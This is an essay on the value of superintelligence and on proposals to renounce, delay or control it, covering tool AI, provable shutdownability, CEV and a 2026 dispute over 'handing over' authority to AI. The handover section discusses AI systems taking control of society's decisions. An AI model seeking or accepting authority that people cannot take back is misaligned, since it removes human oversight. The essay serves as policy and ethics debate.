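In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre predicts that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that the world already has physicists, biologists and doctors, so it needs tools that make them more productive rather than machines that replace them. He admits that curing every disease would take longer, and considers this a real loss.

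Aguirre also wants guarantees that people will stay in control of AI. People should make the important decisions, and whenever a system acts by itself, its builders should be able to state the probability that it will do something harmful and justify that estimate. The best justification would be a mathematical proof that the system has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will make such proofs possible for much longer programs, and eventually for AI systems themselves.

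AI has become far more capable since he wrote. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of these problems. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

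These results support Aguirre's claim about benefits. None of these systems is superintelligent, but they solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A society that never went beyond this level would still have extraordinary help with its research. It might miss a lot, though, since more than 90% of the problems the model tried yielded no published result.

Aguirre's hope for guarantees looks more realistic too. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The harder part may be stating what to prove. A proof covers only what its formal statement describes, and "a person can always shut this system down" is harder to state exactly than a theorem about numbers because it involves people, buildings and power supplies.

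The same progress weakens his case that the tools would be manageable. He thought they probably would be, at least while they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. A society that wants the abilities of 2026 has to control systems that are much more capable and just as general. If his three properties are the right test, such systems would be permitted only if their autonomy were limited.

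Tool AI might not avoid superintelligence. Aguirre would combine several tools into larger systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, although no single component comes close to AGI. If the tools together far surpassed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, the combination would be a superintelligence in the usual sense, which doesn't require autonomy. Aguirre's proposal is better understood as giving up machines that act on their own.

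### What tools would leave undone

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and nobody has to run an experiment. Much other research depends on facts that people can learn only by observing the world, sometimes for a long time. Nielsen mentions the objection that even a large number of superintelligent researchers might therefore help surprisingly little. He expects superintelligence to remove many of these bottlenecks, for instance by using robots to collect data, but he expects new ones to appear. To the extent that slow experiments limit everyone, a society with good tools but no superintelligence would not be far behind one that had it.

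Keeping people in charge creates another bottleneck, because a model can produce mathematics papers much faster than people can absorb them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but is sure that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. As Aaronson points out, the alternative is to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well, which gives people a smaller part in the work.

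Settling other galaxies with tools alone is harder. The self-copying probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's design would need to be autonomous, fairly general and about as good as expert engineers, which is close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent. A society that kept to his limits might have to send people with the probes, in person or as emulations, or prove enough about the probes' behaviour to trust them. On a linear view, this difficulty could matter far more than slower cures, because nearly all the achievable value is in other galaxies. It would matter little to someone who thinks common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future.

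### Whether our biggest problems need more intelligence

Some people doubt that superintelligence would deliver the promised benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy paper from 2025, responds to claims that superintelligence will fix the climate and end poverty. Some enthusiasts want to build AI faster and accept more global warming now, in the hope that superintelligence will solve the problem later.

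The paper's main argument is that these problems are hard because they require coordination. Many people and organisations that usually act in their own short-term interest would have to act differently. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and arrive before it is too late. There may be no such solution for any intelligence to find.

This argument is convincing for some problems. The world already knows how to prevent many deaths from malaria but mainly lacks the money and political will to do so. New technology can also make cooperation easier, though. If clean energy becomes cheaper than coal, countries no longer have to sacrifice much to cut their emissions. The paper accepts that a superintelligence might find a cheap answer to climate change, but says there is a significant chance that it wouldn't. Aguirre thinks AI tools could help people coordinate on such problems.

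The paper also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each suited to the animal's own life. Being more intelligent overall might even be a disadvantage if it took more energy or left an animal with too much information to sort through. So if we call a machine more intelligent, we need to specify at which tasks. But this doesn't undermine the idea of a machine that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, because that definition compares performance task by task and needs no overall scale.

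Other parts of the paper have aged badly. It cites the failures of earlier AI systems and says there is no good reason to assume that fluency with language could lead to scientific creativity. That claim is hard to maintain now that AI has solved so many open problems.

The argument about coordination doesn't depend on how capable AI is. If it is right, people might reach something like common-sense utopia without superintelligence by learning to cooperate, and superintelligence might not get them there if they don't. But the argument addresses today's problems. On a linear view, a civilisation that renounces superintelligence loses mostly the galaxies it never settles and the minds it never creates, and solving poverty and climate change would make up for very little of that loss.

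### Enhanced people and emulated brains

If some work is too hard for ordinary people with good tools, a society could make people more capable. In one proposal from online discussions, a few exceptionally intelligent humans, born that way or enhanced, work out how to build a stable world government. They then decide that emulating brains and gradually making the emulations more intelligent is safer than building a friendly superintelligence. In another, people in a pluralistic society keep enhancing their own abilities, and no group ever gets control of everyone else.

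These routes are attractive because the new minds might have human values from the start. Developers have to work out how to give an AI good values, but an accurate emulation of a kind person should already be kind. Emulations could also do a lot of work. Ten thousand emulated researchers running at a thousand times normal speed would do ten million years of research every year, about as much as all the world's researchers do now.

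*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* points out that nobody understands the brain well enough to emulate it. If only an exact copy would do, the task is far beyond present technology and might even require simulating the whole body. These are strong reasons not to expect emulations soon, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a civilisation could develop them over thousands of years.

Enhancement could also be dangerous. Nielsen warns that brain-computer interfaces and other ways of raising human intelligence may create new opportunities for misuse, although some people hope they would help protect us from AI. Emulation could make tyranny easier, because a ruler could staff the entire police force with copies of one loyal officer.

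Competition might spoil such a future even if nobody meant any harm. Suppose two groups of emulations start at equal size, and one grows 0.1% a year faster because its members spend slightly less on art, friendship and rest. After 10,000 years it outnumbers the other by about 22,000 to one. Both groups' growth must eventually slow, but by then the minds that care least about anything except copying themselves may own nearly everything. A world government could limit copying. In a pluralistic society, the members would have to agree on limits and enforce them together, which is harder when some members live light years away.

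People disagree about whether any of this counts as never building superintelligence. In one online exchange, a writer considering how to avoid an AI takeover said it does, because nobody in such a future builds a superintelligent AI. A commenter found this an unnatural way to put it, because humans who kept redesigning themselves would become more and more artificial, and eventually much more capable than anything people could build this century.

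It may be unclear whether a mind that began as an emulation counts as a human or a machine. After thousands of upgrades, it might have little in common with the person whose brain it copied. The label matters less than which capabilities the society keeps. If its people can become as capable as any machine, the society loses little by renouncing superintelligent machines, but it takes on many of the same dangers. Its main advantage is that it starts with human minds and can change them gradually, which helps only if people notice when a change has gone wrong and can still reverse it.

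### Whether renunciation could last

All these futures require people to go on refusing to build superintelligent machines for a very long time. Suppose each independent settlement has a probability *h* of building one in any given year, and there are N settlements. The probability that nobody has built one after *t* years is

P = e^(−Nht)

For a single society to have an even chance of lasting a million years, *h* must be about one in 1.4 million. With a thousand settlements, *h* must be about one in 1.4 billion for each.

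Even the first few decades could be difficult. Soares points out that advanced AI is software, so its spread is hard to stop. A commenter on another forum expected that, within about ten years, better hardware and algorithms would allow self-improving AI to run in small data centres, then on home servers, and then on ordinary personal computers. Governments might eventually have to confiscate powerful computers and control the sale of their parts. Aguirre is more hopeful because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could require limits built into the hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI but thinks they can still preserve it with relatively little sacrifice if they act soon.

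In the longer run, renouncing superintelligence conflicts with the freedom to leave, because a dissatisfied group might go elsewhere to build one. If the group settled 1,000 light years away, news of what it built would take at least 1,000 years to reach home, and any response would take at least another 1,000. An authority that wanted to prevent this would have to send enforcers with every expedition or forbid people to travel that far. If humanity did renounce superintelligence permanently, Soares would suspect a "permanent bioconservative dictatorship".

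Whether such an authority would be worth having depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Suppose that without it there is a probability *q* that someone eventually builds a superintelligence that destroys everything of value. Suppose also that the authority removes this risk entirely but reduces the expected value of the future by a fraction *c*, which includes the chance that it becomes a tyranny. It does more good than harm only if

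1 − c > 1 − q, or c < q

If *q* is 30%, the authority is worth having only if it reduces the future's value by less than 30%. Someone who cares mainly about freedom might think that constant surveillance alone reduces it by more than that. On a linear view, surveillance might reduce it much less, but a ban on distant settlement would eliminate almost all of it.

Renouncing superintelligence might not require a single permanent authority, though. Jewish dietary laws, for example, have survived for more than two thousand years in scattered communities with no central power to enforce them. The comparison has limits, because those laws survive even if many people break them, while a ban on superintelligence might fail the first time someone breaks it.

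The formula above also assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century as norms become stronger and monitoring improves, the yearly risks sum to about 0.14 over all future time, so a single society has an 87% chance of never building a superintelligence. A society could therefore, in principle, avoid building one forever, but only if the risk keeps falling quickly and new settlements don't raise it again.

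A breach of the renunciation might not be disastrous either. A new superintelligence might have no better weapons than a civilisation that had already reached the limits of technology. Someone might also build one safely, which would end the renunciation but could make the future better.

Others fear that the rules would last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lift, such as the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that become indefinite bans. It argues that an indefinite pause on AI is somewhat plausible and would probably do more harm than good. One reply from online discussions is that governments would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept a global tyranny to maintain it. That would make both tyranny and permanent renunciation less likely.

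Many supporters of restraint want only enough time to build AI safely. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably hold back quite a lot as AI became transformative, despite the downsides of delay. It treats the practical questions as the hard ones, especially whether countries could coordinate such restraint and whether particular forms of it would be desirable.

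### What public calls for restraint ask for

The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence is conditional. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, asks for a prohibition on development that is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". When the statement launched in October, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) likewise described a ban that would last until people could deploy the technology safely.

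The wording requires the ban to last until both conditions hold, but doesn't require it to end then. The ban would be permanent if scientists never agreed or the public never wanted superintelligence. But the statement doesn't call for a permanent ban or oppose AI in general. Its introduction says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

The people who signed the statement have different hopes. Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, talks about what people must do to advance towards superintelligence safely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary",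 and the actor Stephen Fry says we don't need to pursue it to get the most from AI. Harari and Fry might welcome a permanent ban, but neither asks for one in the release. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Aguirre, who co-founded the institute and now directs it, also writes that humanity "may eventually choose" to develop more powerful systems that are less like tools and, he hopes, more like wise benefactors. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

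The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, that would last longer but forbid less. In the Prime Minister's Office's announcement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Under the Compact, AI would do what people want, and people could tell when it was going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how they manage those risks, and bad actors would not get access to AI. The announcement sets no limit on how intelligent AI may become.

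The word "always" makes Burnham's principle stricter than Aguirre's proposal in one respect, because it would rule out ever handing control to the wise benefactors Aguirre hopes for. But the principle would mean permanently giving up superintelligence only if nobody could ever control it. Aguirre thinks the kind of superhuman AI companies are now pursuing would be inherently uncontrollable, while Burnham warns only that people might not be able to guarantee control over AI that improves itself.

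## Who or what could find the best future and steer towards it

A civilisation could have all the energy, time and freedom it needs and still miss a near-best future because nobody knew what to aim for. Soares gave this as one of his reasons against renouncing superintelligence for good. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. It is very hard to know which futures are near-best.
2. More intelligent minds answer hard questions better, including this one.
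3. So people who never build superintelligence will probably never find the answer.
4. Few of the likely futures are near-best, so people who lack the answer probably won't reach one by luck.

### Testing the argument from knowledge

The first premise is easy to accept. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many past injustices ended because the victims protested, went on strike and changed people's minds. Chickens can't do that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds designed to enjoy servitude couldn't do it either, and neither could people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. A civilisation could therefore be wrong forever about how to treat such beings, or whether to create them, without any of them objecting.

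In support of the second premise, Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* that human brains may be unsuited to philosophy, and compared our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Advanced AI might also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But the results would be hard to check. People can verify a proof they could never have found, but they have no comparable test for a theory of value. If a superintelligence reported that the best future contained no humans, people would have to decide whether it was right or faulty.

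The second premise is strongest if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. A mind that is better at discovering facts should then be better at discovering moral facts. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the moral truth would strike most people as weird, and that many would not act on it. Some philosophers think that believing something is wrong always gives you some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If people can instead believe something is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, they may accept the moral truth without changing how they act.

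If moral realism is false, there is no single best future for a superintelligence to find. It could still correct people's factual mistakes and inconsistencies, and tell each of them what they would want after long reflection. That would be valuable, but two people who reasoned flawlessly might still want different futures. And someone who only wants their family and friends to live well, in a world that isn't terrible, may already know what they want.

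Under either theory, the third step is weaker than it looks. Ordinary people could spend millions of years on moral philosophy, and enhanced humans or emulated brains might be much better at it. The step holds only if some moral questions are too hard for all of them.

Learning more about morality may also not change how people act. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people don't generally behave as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that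 return.

To use invented numbers, suppose a civilisation has a 10% chance of finding out what is best and, if it does, a 5% chance of caring enough to act on it. Its chance of doing both is 0.5%. A superintelligence that raised the first figure to 90% would raise the chance of both ninefold, to 4.5%. The civilisation would still almost certainly fail, and more intelligence would hardly help further.

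The fourth premise assumes that people cannot hit a small target without aiming at it. But evolution produced flight several times without aiming for it, and people seeking their own prosperity have made the whole world richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would be enough, because it gives people little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and the best experiences may belong to minds they could never become. Pursuing good things only as a means to something else would not be enough either. Someone who values books because they are useful will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

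### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for superintelligence that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand. He imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. What Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition is for box B, since Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

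Under the proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the aim is an AI that does what people want rather than what they tell it to do.

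Yudkowsky describes three problems that make some extrapolations less reliable than others. *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. *Muddle* means that they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and it ranges from results they would readily agree with to results they would find incomprehensible.

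Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

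Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone now alive and weight them equally. Defenders say this is simple and relatively uncontroversial, and that people's extrapolated wishes could include a different weighting. But animals, digital minds and people not yet born would have a say only if the humans counted at the start would come to want them to. If most people would still be indifferent to digital minds after reflection, the procedure would never correct the mistake of leaving those minds out.

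One defender, in an online discussion, thought the choice of whose brain to extrapolate might matter little. This person predicted that extrapolating theirs alone would give the same answer as extrapolating everyone's, because their selfish desires would soon be satisfied and they would want everyone else's wishes included. That may be true of some people, but not of someone who, after reflection, still wanted the whole universe to honour one religion.

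The other main objection is that people's wishes might not converge. The procedure would then mostly forbid things. It might protect humanity from disasters nearly everyone would regret, but it would leave undecided how to use most galaxies, and on a linear view those galaxies hold nearly all the value.

### Why broad agreement is doubtful

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. Some readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, although they accept that people already agree on a great deal.

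Much of that agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfying preferences matters can both support hospitals. Their ideal lives diverge as technology improves, because the ideal life for pleasure may approach unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences left.

People also agree partly because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but came under heavy pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president received a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

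People have not reflected on morality for very long, so their views may not have had time to move far apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. If moral reflection is a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles the expected gap. But this model assumes that good arguments don't draw people towards the same views, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

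Many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and adopted democracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems that societies tend to move towards what is morally best, because we judge the changes by modern values and so were bound to find that history had moved towards those values. The changes could also be due to historical accident or to the economic success of liberal societies, and that success might not continue once human labour has no economic value.

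Even two people who became classical utilitarians might want different futures. To want the same one, they would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts to guide them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they chose the same structure from an astronomical number of possibilities. This is much less of a problem for easygoing views, which don't require such exact agreement.

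### Trade between groups with different aims

People who disagree can still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. In a moral trade, at least one side exchanges something to make the world better, as when someone pays to set a caged bird free.

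Suppose 99.9% of people would be completely satisfied if a common-sense utopia filled the Milky Way, while 0.1% hold a linear view. If they divide all 20 billion reachable galaxies, including the Milky Way, in proportion to their numbers, the majority gets 99.9% of the Milky Way and scores 0.999 by its own standards. The minority gets 20 million galaxies' worth and scores 0.001 by its own. If the minority then trades its thousandth of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, the majority's score rises to 1 and the minority's rises to within one 20-billionth of 1.

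This works because the majority hardly cares about distant galaxies. But if both groups have linear views and want incompatible things, one group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. They can still benefit if some use of a galaxy is nearly as good on both views, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose this hybrid use is 90% as good as the ideal on each view. Two groups of equal size could then use every galaxy this way and both score 0.9, instead of the 0.5 they would get by splitting the galaxies evenly. A small minority gains much less, because the majority has little reason to compromise.

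| What the majority wants | Majority's score before and after trade | Minority's score before and after trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common-sense utopia in the Milky Way | 0.999, then 1 | 0.001, then almost 1 |
| As many galaxies as possible, with no hybrid use | 0.999 both times | 0.001 both times |
| As many galaxies as possible, with a 90% hybrid | 0.999 or slightly more | 0.001, then at most 0.009 |

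In the last row, the majority switches about 1% of all galaxies to the hybrid use and gets the minority's galaxies in return. The majority loses nothing, since 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, and the minority gets 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

If the correct view is linear, its prospects depend on how many other people also want as much of the universe as possible. Few people do now, and those who do tend to be altruists. But great wealth might change this, because people who have satisfied their ordinary desires may start wanting more galaxies as collector's items, or more shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist in their sense, about one in a hundred of those competing for distant galaxies would be.

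Superintelligence could make such trades easier by drafting unbreakable contracts and finding bargains that nobody had noticed. People could also trade without it, for example by agreeing on claims to distant galaxies before anyone sets out. Timing may matter more, because people who are not yet rich might give up distant galaxies for modest comforts, but may care only about galaxies once they have those comforts. Trade fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them shares the correct view, or if a majority bans whatever the minority values most.

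### How threats could undo the gains

If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could commit to mistreating vast numbers of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

The damage depends on how bad the threatened outcome is. If threats that people carry out use up a fraction *t* of all resources, and each unit of bad counts *k* times as much as a unit of good, an otherwise ideal future is worth

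v = (1 − t) − kt

When *t* is 1%, the future is worth 0.98 if *k* is 1, but −0.01 if *k* is 100, which is worse than extinction. With *k* at 100, the future would be mostly great only if threats used less than about 0.5% of resources.

People can also lose a lot through threats that nobody carries out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others and more willing to give up resources to protect victims, so they could lose most of what they have to extortion. The law already forbids much blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that rival groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. They say they have not studied the subject closely and that little has been published on it, partly because research on threats could make threats more likely.

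If people can prevent threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future according to every view except linear ones. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer study lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

### Giving instructions to a mind far above ours

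All of this assumes that people can tell a superintelligence what they want. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that they could do so sensibly, even if it always obeyed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he points out that nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never have thought of. So he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans.

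In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when colonies start dying. In the second, they can act freely and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this beforehand, because they have no concept of a farm.

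Stricter rules prevent the farms but also most of the help. If humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain a fungus. If they may only do things the ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug. In another memoir, the humans may change anything except the ant hill, which is sacred. The ants never learn what a planet is, while the humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants on Earth.

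In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It concludes, after some controversy, that they would like to travel in spaceships at nearly the speed of light. The council's method closely resembles coherent extrapolated volition. Conitzer questions whether its question is meaningful, since ants that understood spaceflight would no longer be much like ants. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would make an AI more cautious in such cases, but a cautious council would change little about the ants' lives.

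The comparison may exaggerate the problem. Humans have language and can ask questions, and a patient teacher might explain almost anything to them over a lifetime. Conitzer considers this possibility but sees no reason to be confident in it. He notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He also assumes people's brains stay roughly as they are. Enhanced humans might understand much more, and a society could choose to build AI only somewhat more capable than its citizens.

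If Conitzer is right, the people who most need a superintelligence's advice about the best future would be least able to judge it. He thinks moral realism would make this less worrying, because a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to work out what is right. But he also asks whether we would accept its advice if it told us to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a certain kind of lizard.

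### Viatopia and the long reflection

Perhaps nobody has to choose a final destination yet. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a halfway stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody knows what that future will look like. Just as lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to go, a society could aim for material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many options open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and try to ensure that better arguments win over time.

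MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing an ideal society, which has a long record of producing utopias that later generations found appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. One reader asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different choices from this second approach, since people solving problems one by one would also want wealth and safety. The difference is clearest when a quick solution would close off options, as a permanent world government might.

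The long reflection, an earlier idea of MacAskill and Toby Ord, is one specific form that viatopia could take. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time debating what the best society would be before committing to anything. Another form might have no shared period of debate, with groups trading and experimenting while none could impose its answer on the rest.

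Both ideas face the objection that they only postpone the choice. Somebody still has to decide when the reflection is over and what to do if people still disagree. The rules for deciding may also favour some answers from the start. A majority vote could ban whatever a small group values, while bargaining might protect it. One reader suggested relying on markets, with taxes to correct their failures. Another replied that an efficient market can still leave billions of people in poverty, so the outcome would depend mostly on how people redistributed wealth.

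Postponing a choice is still useful if people will understand it better later and can still choose differently. The objection is more serious if the waiting period never ends, or if whoever manages it becomes too powerful to remove. A critic in one online discussion also questioned whether a society should aim for a near-best future at all. The critic preferred to keep improving institutions and people's moral psychology, and accepted that humanity might then settle somewhere very good without ever reaching the best. Humanity would lose little value this way if an easygoing view is right, but could lose almost all of it if a fussy one is.

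The idea of viatopia is a reason not to renounce superintelligence permanently, because doing so would close off every future that needs it. It is an equally strong reason not to give a machine authority that nobody can take back.

### The 2026 dispute over handing over decisions

This last possibility became a public controversy in November 2026, when Mills reported in Axios on the 25th that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse it control. They compare this with giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

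The comparison is convincing only where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, and people can count those deaths, but they can't settle in the same way whether the Milky Way should contain ordinary people or unfamiliar minds.

The article also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and had suggested that AI might one day lead research or help distribute economic resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

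Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Castro reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". OpenAI later gave human agency over the future as its reason both to keep building AI and to propose limits on it.

On the day the Axios article appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said Axios had confused governing society with completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI closely when it helps build its successors.

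Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they talked about human control without changing what their companies were building (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its article, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

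Some people who expect a handover to AI do not want one. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives his own views on where more capable AI is taking society. The essay came from a lecture, and The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said there that people in the industry share the intuition that AI will inevitably take charge, but not the belief that this would be good. He urged his audience to reject the assumption that it is inevitable. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other outcome once superintelligence exists, and thought it much better than everyone dying.

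Some critics doubted the denials. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as doomed. Amodei and Altman both reject that conclusion, since each expects people to stay in charge of AI more capable than themselves.

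## The cost of delaying superintelligence or giving it up

If most of the achievable value depends on superintelligence, that counts against giving it up permanently but not against delaying it. Even the strongest critics of present AI development may want only a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban with no end date, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have helped make it safe.

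### What each year of delay costs

Bostrom cautiously estimates that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to contain 10¹³ stars, and supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so if each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10²³ lives. The loss is greater if people can run on computers. He estimates that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷, so a star could support 10²⁵ people. Each second of delay then loses up to 10²⁹ lives.

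These numbers are enormous, but they are a tiny share of what is possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for only one billion, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total. Bostrom therefore concludes that it is worth waiting more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. (Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.)

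We can also measure the loss by how much of the universe the expansion of space puts out of reach. The part we can reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. A small percentage change in a sphere's radius changes its volume by about three times that percentage, so we lose 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, of that volume each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion.

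| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | one in 550 million | about 36 |
| 1,000 years | one in 5.5 million | about 3,600 |
| 1 million years | one in 5,500 (0.02%) | about 3.6 million |

A delay of about 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable galaxies. Ord infers that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by even one part in 5 billion. Only much longer delays would lose a large share of the galaxies, about 20% for a billion years and about 80% for ten billion.

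These figures are for delays in settling space. They apply to delays in superintelligence only if settlement has to wait for it, and the most detailed design for settling other galaxies doesn't assume superintelligence.

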